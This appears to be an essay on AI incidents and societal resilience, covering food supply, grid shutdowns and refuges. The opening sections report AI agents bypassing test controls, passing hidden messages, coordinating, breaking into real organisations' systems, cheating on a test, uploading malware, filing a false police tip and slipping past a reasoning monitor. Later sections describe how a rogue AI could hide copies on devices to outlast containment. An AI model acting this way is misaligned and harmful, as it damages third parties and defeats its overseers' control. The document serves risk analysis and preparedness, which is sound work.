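In 2026, AI models broke into real systems without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. During training and security tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They left each other messages in a shared software store, divided up the work, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

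The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which fits the expectation that some AI systems will cause harm in pursuit of narrow goals. Many of them had already found the answer they needed, but they misunderstood how OpenAI was marking the test and kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

OpenAI's first repair shows why the order of recovery matters. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team removed exposed login details and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the agents' messages. But the people leading the response didn't know the agents had been using the store to communicate, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. Restarting a power grid before anyone has eliminated the threat carries the same danger on a larger scale.

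OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

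In one of the three break-ins, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the library's automatic defences removed it. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder behaviour on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got round restrictions on paid or protected data, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic attributes most of this to "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

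In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police on 18 July while inventing and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited several risky actions but not submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

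None of these incidents came to light quickly.

| Incident | Began | Company understood or reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models' secret messages and later break-ins | 12 May | 19 July | About 10 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | 7 October | About 12 weeks |

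Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an independent tester, the UK AI Security Institute, also had an incident. Its researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

### From small failures to large ones

In these incidents, the models' access ranged from a web form to administrator control of computer clusters at two companies, but the harm varied much less. The models obtained login details and some private data, and the companies reported no deaths or lasting damage to essential services.

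None of these incidents was a failed bid for lasting power. Anthropic found no sign that its models had coordinated with one another, hidden evidence or pursued goals beyond the task. OpenAI's agents came closer, because they did coordinate, and some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. If copies of one model can start cooperating by accident, that gives some support to Finnveden's fear that AI systems would join forces, though it is weaker evidence about systems with conflicting goals.

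The case for expecting larger partial failures is stronger for accidents than for attempted takeovers. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident", which holds that accidents are inevitable in systems with many interacting parts and little slack because nobody can foresee every way small faults will combine. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to systems that already fit this description. Jackson expects many outcomes between abundance and extinction, and cites earlier work that sketched AI incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. He argues that countries able to limit such losses could overtake rivals that developed advanced AI first.

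This is a strong case for resilience against partial failures. But the earlier work based its scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. None of these involved an opponent trying to keep control, so we can't infer from them how an attempted takeover would go.

The 2026 incidents were recoverable mostly because the models weren't trying to stay, though some simple defences, such as the code library's scanner, did work. The incidents therefore don't show that people could recover from a large one. OpenAI's agents had about ten weeks between their first secret message and the alert that exposed them. A system that had spent that time copying itself to other computers might have been past the short window in which Gruetzemacher thinks people could still find it.

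The companies could also get outside help because the rest of the world was working normally. OpenAI called in specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Such help might not be available in a global catastrophe.

The record contains only incidents that somebody found. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the break-ins. They would have missed the one involving the code library, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat it as a simulation. A model trying to deceive its monitors would presumably be harder to catch.

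Even a complete record would prove little if it were short. Suppose people had recovered from ten serious incidents out of ten. If each incident had a 26 per cent chance of being irrecoverable, they would still recover from all ten about one time in twenty. Ruling out a chance as low as 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 recoveries in a row. The calculation also assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when each year's AI systems are more capable than the last.

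More capable models do not necessarily behave worse. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the code library incident, the model responsible for it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems.

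### Whether small failures lead to action

Small failures might still protect people indirectly, by persuading them to prepare for larger ones. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with in advance. That could work only if people survive the early crises and learn from them, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt both.

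In July 2026 the companies acted quickly once an incident became public. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and found its first three incidents on 24 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, Anthropic also changed its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for internal evaluations as well.

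OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and put more computing power into monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic now both say that safety may require controlling the pace of AI development, and Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable arrangement for doing so.

In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was. Development continued after the disclosure. OpenAI's August account of the incident mentions its upcoming Astra model, and by December two Astra models had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network.

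The companies' fixes also target the failures they had just had. Anthropic's pre-release tests now cover the incidents it found, but it thinks other gaps probably remain. Both companies describe changes to test environments, monitoring and training, which strengthen prevention and early response. These changes don't give a water company manual controls or a city a food reserve, so incidents at AI companies won't necessarily lead to resilience elsewhere.

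Much of the action in July depended on one company choosing to publish. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting, and want developers to set clear rules for escalating incidents and practise following them. A rule that treated any unauthorised internet access as an emergency would have applied to OpenAI's agents in late May, about six weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

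## Surviving without power, networks or trade

AI companies responded to the 2026 incidents by halting their own tests and locking away a model. Governments facing an AI system that had spread across the public internet would have much worse options. They might have to switch off data centres, networks or even electricity, and people would have to live without them until the danger passed. No country has ever cut its own electricity for months, so researchers' knowledge of how to survive such a shutdown comes mostly from studies of solar storms, nuclear war and other disasters in which nobody is trying to prevent a recovery.

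### When leaders would order a shutdown

Gruetzemacher ranks the infrastructure AI systems need roughly by how much its loss would harm people, from data centres and networks up to electricity. Closing some data centres would interrupt services. A network shutdown of only a few days could stop deliveries across a country, because supply chains run on digital systems. A worldwide power shutdown would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

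He suggests that authorities take each of these steps only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the step would cause. Under that rule, anything that makes a shutdown less deadly lets leaders order it sooner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escaped AI system might kill all 8 billion people, and that a power shutdown would certainly stop it but would kill 400 million. A leader who wanted to minimise expected deaths would order the shutdown only if the chance of extinction were above 5 per cent. If stores of food, medicine and fuel cut the deaths from the shutdown to 40 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5 per cent. If the shutdown had only a 50 per cent chance of working, the thresholds would double to 10 and 1 per cent.

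The lower threshold matters because early evidence would probably be weak. Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification before anyone cuts the power, but concedes that it may not come quickly. Food and power reserves would therefore make the shutdown a threat that leaders could carry out, and it has no deterrent value otherwise. But a lower threshold also means more false alarms. A leader who acted on a 0.5 per cent chance would be killing 40 million people unnecessarily 199 times out of 200, so even well-prepared governments would hesitate.

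According to Gruetzemacher, no state has yet acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

### Farming without industry

The study that most closely matches a long power shutdown is *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues. They assume that a disaster such as an extreme solar storm has destroyed all unshielded electronics, and that industry stays down indefinitely. They base their harvest estimate on yields from before modern farming. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40 per cent below the world average in 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70 per cent below it. They estimate that the harvest would fall by 60 per cent.

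They then look for ways to make up the difference. People would halve the 35 per cent of food now lost after harvest and stop feeding edible crops to livestock or turning them into biofuel. Beans and other legumes would add nitrogen to the soil, and ash from wood buried in landfills would supply potassium. The world's 1.4 billion cattle could pull ploughs, with one animal for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, compared with a typical pre-industrial figure of one for every 7.4. With these changes, farming would meet 115 per cent of human needs.

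Losing 13 per cent of the food on the way to people would use up this narrow margin. The food would also be in the wrong places.

| Continent | Food produced per person per day (kcal) | Months of stored food |
|---|---|---|
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 |
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 |
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 |
| World | 2,400 | 4.1 |

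Cole and colleagues propose moving 280 million people out of Europe and 160 million out of Africa, mostly to North America, in wind-powered ships that would carry grain on the way back. The world's stored food would last four months, so moving everyone before it ran out would require transporting more than 3.5 million people a day. Cole and colleagues add that fishing, new farmland and calories extracted from crop residues would probably make moves between continents unnecessary.

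The analysis covers only what is technically possible and leaves economics and politics for later work, so it omits serious obstacles. Most of the new farm workers would have no experience of farming by hand, someone would have to make their tools, and countries with spare food would have to share it.

A deliberate shutdown would be milder in one important way, because the equipment would still work when the power returned. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, farmers still have some fuel, fertiliser and pesticide in the first year after a loss of infrastructure, and run out later. A shutdown lasting a few months would resemble that first year. Pumped water, refrigerated medicines and hospital generators could all fail within days, so they might be more urgent problems than food.

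### Trade after a shutdown

Many countries depend on imported food. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which supply about 60 per cent of the calories people eat. Their model links countries by the amount each sold to the others in 2022. They cut each of a country's exports by the same percentage as the estimated fall in its yields. The yield estimates come from Moersdorf and colleagues for a loss of infrastructure and from a separate crop-modelling study for nuclear war.

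If infrastructure failed and all stocks of fuel and fertiliser ran out, most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports. After a nuclear war between India and Pakistan whose smoke dimmed the sun, most would lose 50 to 100 per cent. If both disasters happened together, many would lose 70 to 100 per cent. The cold from the smoke would hit the big northern exporters hardest, whereas the loss of fertiliser and fuel would affect nearly every country to a similar degree.

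These figures are probably too optimistic for a shutdown, because Jehn and colleagues changed only yields and assumed that ports, payments and shipping would work as before. In the model, countries also keep exporting food when their own people are hungry. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes, eats 70 and sells 30. If its harvest falls to 70 tonnes, the model still has it export 30%, or 21 tonnes, which leaves 49 for its own people. A real government would be more likely to ban exports, and its customers would get nothing.

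The model also shows that an intelligent attacker could do most harm by targeting the most active exporters. The trade network collapsed once Jehn and colleagues had removed 10 to 20 per cent of them, whereas trade declined slowly when countries were removed at random.

In an opinion piece, *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, Jehn asks governments to include continent-wide blackouts in their national risk assessments and to agree in advance on trade rules for such an emergency. These rules would directly address the danger of export bans, if countries kept to them. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists AI among the possible causes of a sudden worldwide food crisis.

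Some well-known research on emergency food would be of little use in a shutdown. *Feeding Everyone* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2015) estimates that mushrooms, methane-fed bacteria and other unusual foods could feed humanity for five years without normal farming, but only if infrastructure, cooperation and trade largely survived. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could cope without farms or foreign trade, but it also assumes undamaged infrastructure. In a shutdown, people would have fields and sunlight but no factories, so funders preparing for a shutdown should buy hand tools before investing in factories that make bacterial protein.

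### A $30 million plan

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, mention that people might deliberately cause a global blackout to stop a rogue AI. They estimate that hardening the world's power grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost around $100 billion, and propose a backup plan costing about $30 million.

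About $5 million of this would pay for shortwave radio, which works across oceans without the internet. Ten large stations would send messages to 4,000 self-powered receivers, each connected to a laptop and a printer. About 80 per cent of the world's people would be able to reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The printed instructions would explain how to make water safe, build a wood-burning stove or turn a car into a horse-drawn cart. The rest of the money would pay for testing the instructions on untrained people and helping governments plan where everyone should go.

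Radio is well suited to a network shutdown, but an AI system with access to a transmitter could broadcast false instructions. Listeners would need a way to check who was speaking, such as a list of codes printed in advance.

The plan includes no large food stores, because Denkenberger and colleagues think that storing years of food would cost too much and worsen malnutrition in the meantime. Even a two-month supply for 8 billion people, at 600 grams of grain per person per day, would require about 290 million tonnes. At $250 a tonne, that would cost $72 billion, not including the cost of building silos. It would also take about a tenth of a year's world grain harvest off the market.

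Denkenberger and colleagues compared their plan with spending on AI safety, using two sets of estimates. One came largely from Denkenberger and an audience poll at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other from Sandberg. The audience thought a global loss of industry would destroy 16 per cent of the value of humanity's long-term future on average, and that $30 million of preparation would prevent 40 per cent of that loss. Sandberg's figures were 7 and 3 per cent. The last dollar of the plan would do 20 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety on the first set of estimates, but a twentieth as much on Sandberg's.

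Most of this disagreement is about how much radios and printed instructions could achieve, which nobody has tested. Both sets of estimates still support initial spending, because people had spent less than $100,000 directly on such plans. Neither set includes the chance of a deliberate shutdown. Adding even 0.1 per cent a year for that would roughly double Sandberg's estimate of the chance of a global loss of industry.

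When Denkenberger and colleagues posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, they said that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.

### Resilient food against AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison for foods that need little sunlight, mainly as preparation for nuclear winter. The calculation multiplies the chance of a catastrophe, the share of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, and the share of that loss that preparation would prevent. Because every input is uncertain, a computer repeats the calculation up to 32,000 times with different values from each input's range. The table gives the average inputs and the results.

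| | Survey model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war each year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Value of the next dollar, compared with AI safety | 400 times | 100 times |
| Value of the 100 millionth dollar, compared with AI safety | 6 times | 3 to 4 times |

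For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that doubling the total work would prevent 3 per cent of the bad outcomes, and that about 500 researchers would be working on the problem when dangerous systems arrived. On these assumptions, and counting the recruits that each new researcher attracts, one more researcher would prevent about 0.02 per cent of the bad outcomes over a career costing $6 million.

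The survey is weak evidence. Denkenberger and colleagues sent it to 32 specialists in global catastrophes and received eight replies, two of them from the paper's own authors. Four of the eight respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, the organisation that ran the survey and develops resilient foods. The questions also presupposed that preparation would do some good. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and expect them to bias the results in favour of resilient food. Sandberg's model does not use the survey, but he is also one of the paper's authors.

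The 2022 comparison also depends on beliefs about AI that have since changed. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that resilient foods would lose their value once very advanced AI arrived, because it would either destroy humanity or provide far better technology for coping with failed harvests. If work on resilient foods stayed useful for only five years, roughly the time Krueger gives AI to surpass people in every area, its value would fall to a quarter in the survey model and a fifteenth in Sandberg's. The paper's inputs also imply an average risk from AI of about 5 per cent, while the mean estimate from AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was about three times as high.

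With both changes, the next dollar for resilient food would still do about 33 times as much good as one for AI safety in the survey model, and about twice as much in Sandberg's. The 100 millionth dollar would do half as much good as one for AI safety in the survey model, and less than a tenth as much in Sandberg's. The case for a small programme is therefore much stronger than the case for a large one. The comparison may also overstate the value of AI safety spending, since AI companies now spend heavily on alignment and another dollar may achieve less than it would have in 2022.

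In their comparison, Denkenberger and colleagues count no benefit from food preparation in an AI catastrophe, which they treat as likely to mean extinction. They therefore accept the claim that such preparation is worthless if AI failure is total, but still find the first spending on it worthwhile because of the risk of nuclear war and failed harvests.

They also offer a rare estimate of how much harm complacency might do, calculating that it would cancel about 1 per cent of the benefit of resilient food. When scientists began predicting nuclear winter in the 1980s, the expected deaths from a nuclear war rose roughly tenfold, yet stockpiles fell by only about 20 per cent while the Cold War lasted. If fear has so little effect on arsenals, the reassurance of resilient food should have little effect too. AI companies may respond more strongly to reassurance, since they can release a riskier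 model much faster than a government can build warheads.

### What refuges could add

For Beckstead, a refuge matters only if its survivors could help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could. A shutdown would rarely meet that condition, because billions of people would still be alive at the start, with nearly all the world's grain, tools and farmland. The people and supplies in a refuge would add almost nothing to that.

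Many unplanned refuges already exist. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. A nuclear submarine can keep more than 100 people underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern infrastructure.

Beckstead concludes that refuges would be most useful for isolation and coordination. Scattered survivors of a terrible pandemic, for example, might have food in one place, skilled people in another and no way to bring them together. A refuge would have both, along with a group used to working as a team. Even so, he would rather fund general stocks of food, skills and equipment, or tests of how fast people could increase food production.

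Isolation would also help in a shutdown, because a site that had never been connected to the internet could keep software and repair manuals that the AI system had no chance to alter. Its staff could use them to practise restarting a local grid.

The case for refuges is stronger if most people die. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes "surface-independence" as the ideal, meaning a refuge cut off from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. It should be secret, permanently occupied and able to feed itself, and hold enough people to repopulate the world. Baum and colleagues suggest making food by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing plants indoors, and running pipes into rock or groundwater to carry off waste heat. A refuge designed to outlast industry could still depend on it for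 the spare parts this machinery would need.

Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, prefer remote islands. They reply to Beckstead that even a 1 per cent increase in the chance of survival is worth considering. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they enforced quarantines. Their ideal island would be thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, with fertile soil, high ground, a harbour and between 100 and 1,000 inhabitants. Turchin and Green think only a few of the world's roughly one million islands would be suitable.

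Turchin and Green also consider hostile AI. In one of their scenarios, a faulty command or computer virus makes a large drone army attack people everywhere, and islanders survive because the drones eventually run out of fuel, batteries or ammunition. This is a plausible partial failure, because nobody is resupplying the drones, but a more capable AI system could build new ones. Turchin and Green suggest that such a system might decide that hunting small, distant groups would take too many resources, but add that it could decide differently later.

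### Restarting while the AI is still there

Recovery from a solar storm can begin as soon as the storm ends, but restoring networks after an AI incident might also restore the threat. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI system could hide pieces of itself in advance on many phones and household devices. A small program would monitor the news for signs that people were relaxing containment, then reassemble the system. The new copy would run slowly but would have learned from its first failure.

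People would therefore want to search every device before reconnecting it, but they could search only for as long as they could live without networks. Suppose there are 1,000 hidden copies and each month of searching removes half of those that remain. About 60 copies would be left after four months, when the world's stored food might be running out, and about one after ten months. It would take 14 months to be 94 per cent sure of having removed them all, and a single missed copy could be enough to start again.

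No country is likely to store 14 months of food for this purpose. A better approach is to restore services in an order that keeps the AI system contained. Gruetzemacher suggests authorities might restore electricity while leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected. If they had cut only the power, they would first have to disable the networks. With electricity, people could pump water, refrigerate medicine and refine fuel, and the search could continue for much longer.

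Recovery is possible only if power stations, waterworks and food distributors can run without networks. Grid operators normally coordinate a restart through telephone and data links, so they would need radios and staff who had practised using manual controls. Paying for that practice may be a better investment than a larger granary, because it shortens the time people depend on stored food.

Gruetzemacher discusses two other ways to remove the threat. One is a "hunter/killer" AI, proposed by the RAND researcher Vermeer, which would find and destroy the rogue system. It would probably need as much freedom as the rogue system, so people would have to trust it completely. The other is to replace all the computers and network equipment. That would give people nearly complete confidence that the rogue system was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already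 close to existential, because an AI system in hiding would give people every reason to think it was gone. Replacement would also require chip factories, which contain many computers themselves.

He adds that a recovery can fail even if electricity is restored. If emergency powers left a few people in permanent control, or the rebuilt systems left no way to shut AI down again, society would be less able to deal with the next incident.

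### Three kinds of recovery

What people could recover, and which preparations would help, depends on how the attack ended.

| How the attack ended | What people could restore | Most useful preparations |
|---|---|---|
| People contained the AI system | Electricity, then networks in stages | Several months of food and medicine, manual controls, clean computers and software |
| The fighting destroyed the industry that the AI system needed | Farming and local government, then industry over years or decades | Seeds, hand tools, draught animals, printed instructions, radio, refuges |
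| The AI system won and stayed | Only what it allowed | Food stores and remote refuges, which might save some lives |

Either side could destroy industry. An AI system that misjudged its position might wreck the power grid it ran on, and Gruetzemacher notes that desperate governments could use nuclear weapons or electromagnetic pulses to force a shutdown. Without data centres, the AI system might no longer be a serious threat, but people would face something close to the disaster that Cole and colleagues modelled.

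If burning cities also darkened the sky, farming would fail too. *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) concludes that people could still feed everyone, with some preparation. They would extract calories from dead leaves, grow mushrooms on leaves and dead trees, and give the residue to cattle and rabbits. This again depends on people cooperating on a huge scale in terrible conditions.

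Beckstead's case for coordination is strongest here, because a few organised groups with tools and knowledge could determine how quickly a region recovered. Denkenberger and colleagues (2021) give several reasons why civilisation might never fully recover. People have already used up the most accessible fossil fuels, the climate may be less stable than it was when farming began, and survivors might lose technical knowledge for good. On the other hand, survivors could find metals in landfills, and nobody could build advanced AI again for a long time. Survivors who rebuilt computers would have to be careful about reading old disks, which might still hold copies of the system that attacked them.

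If an AI system won and stayed in power, people would have no such choices to make. Small hidden stores of food would then be safer than a national reserve, which the system could seize.
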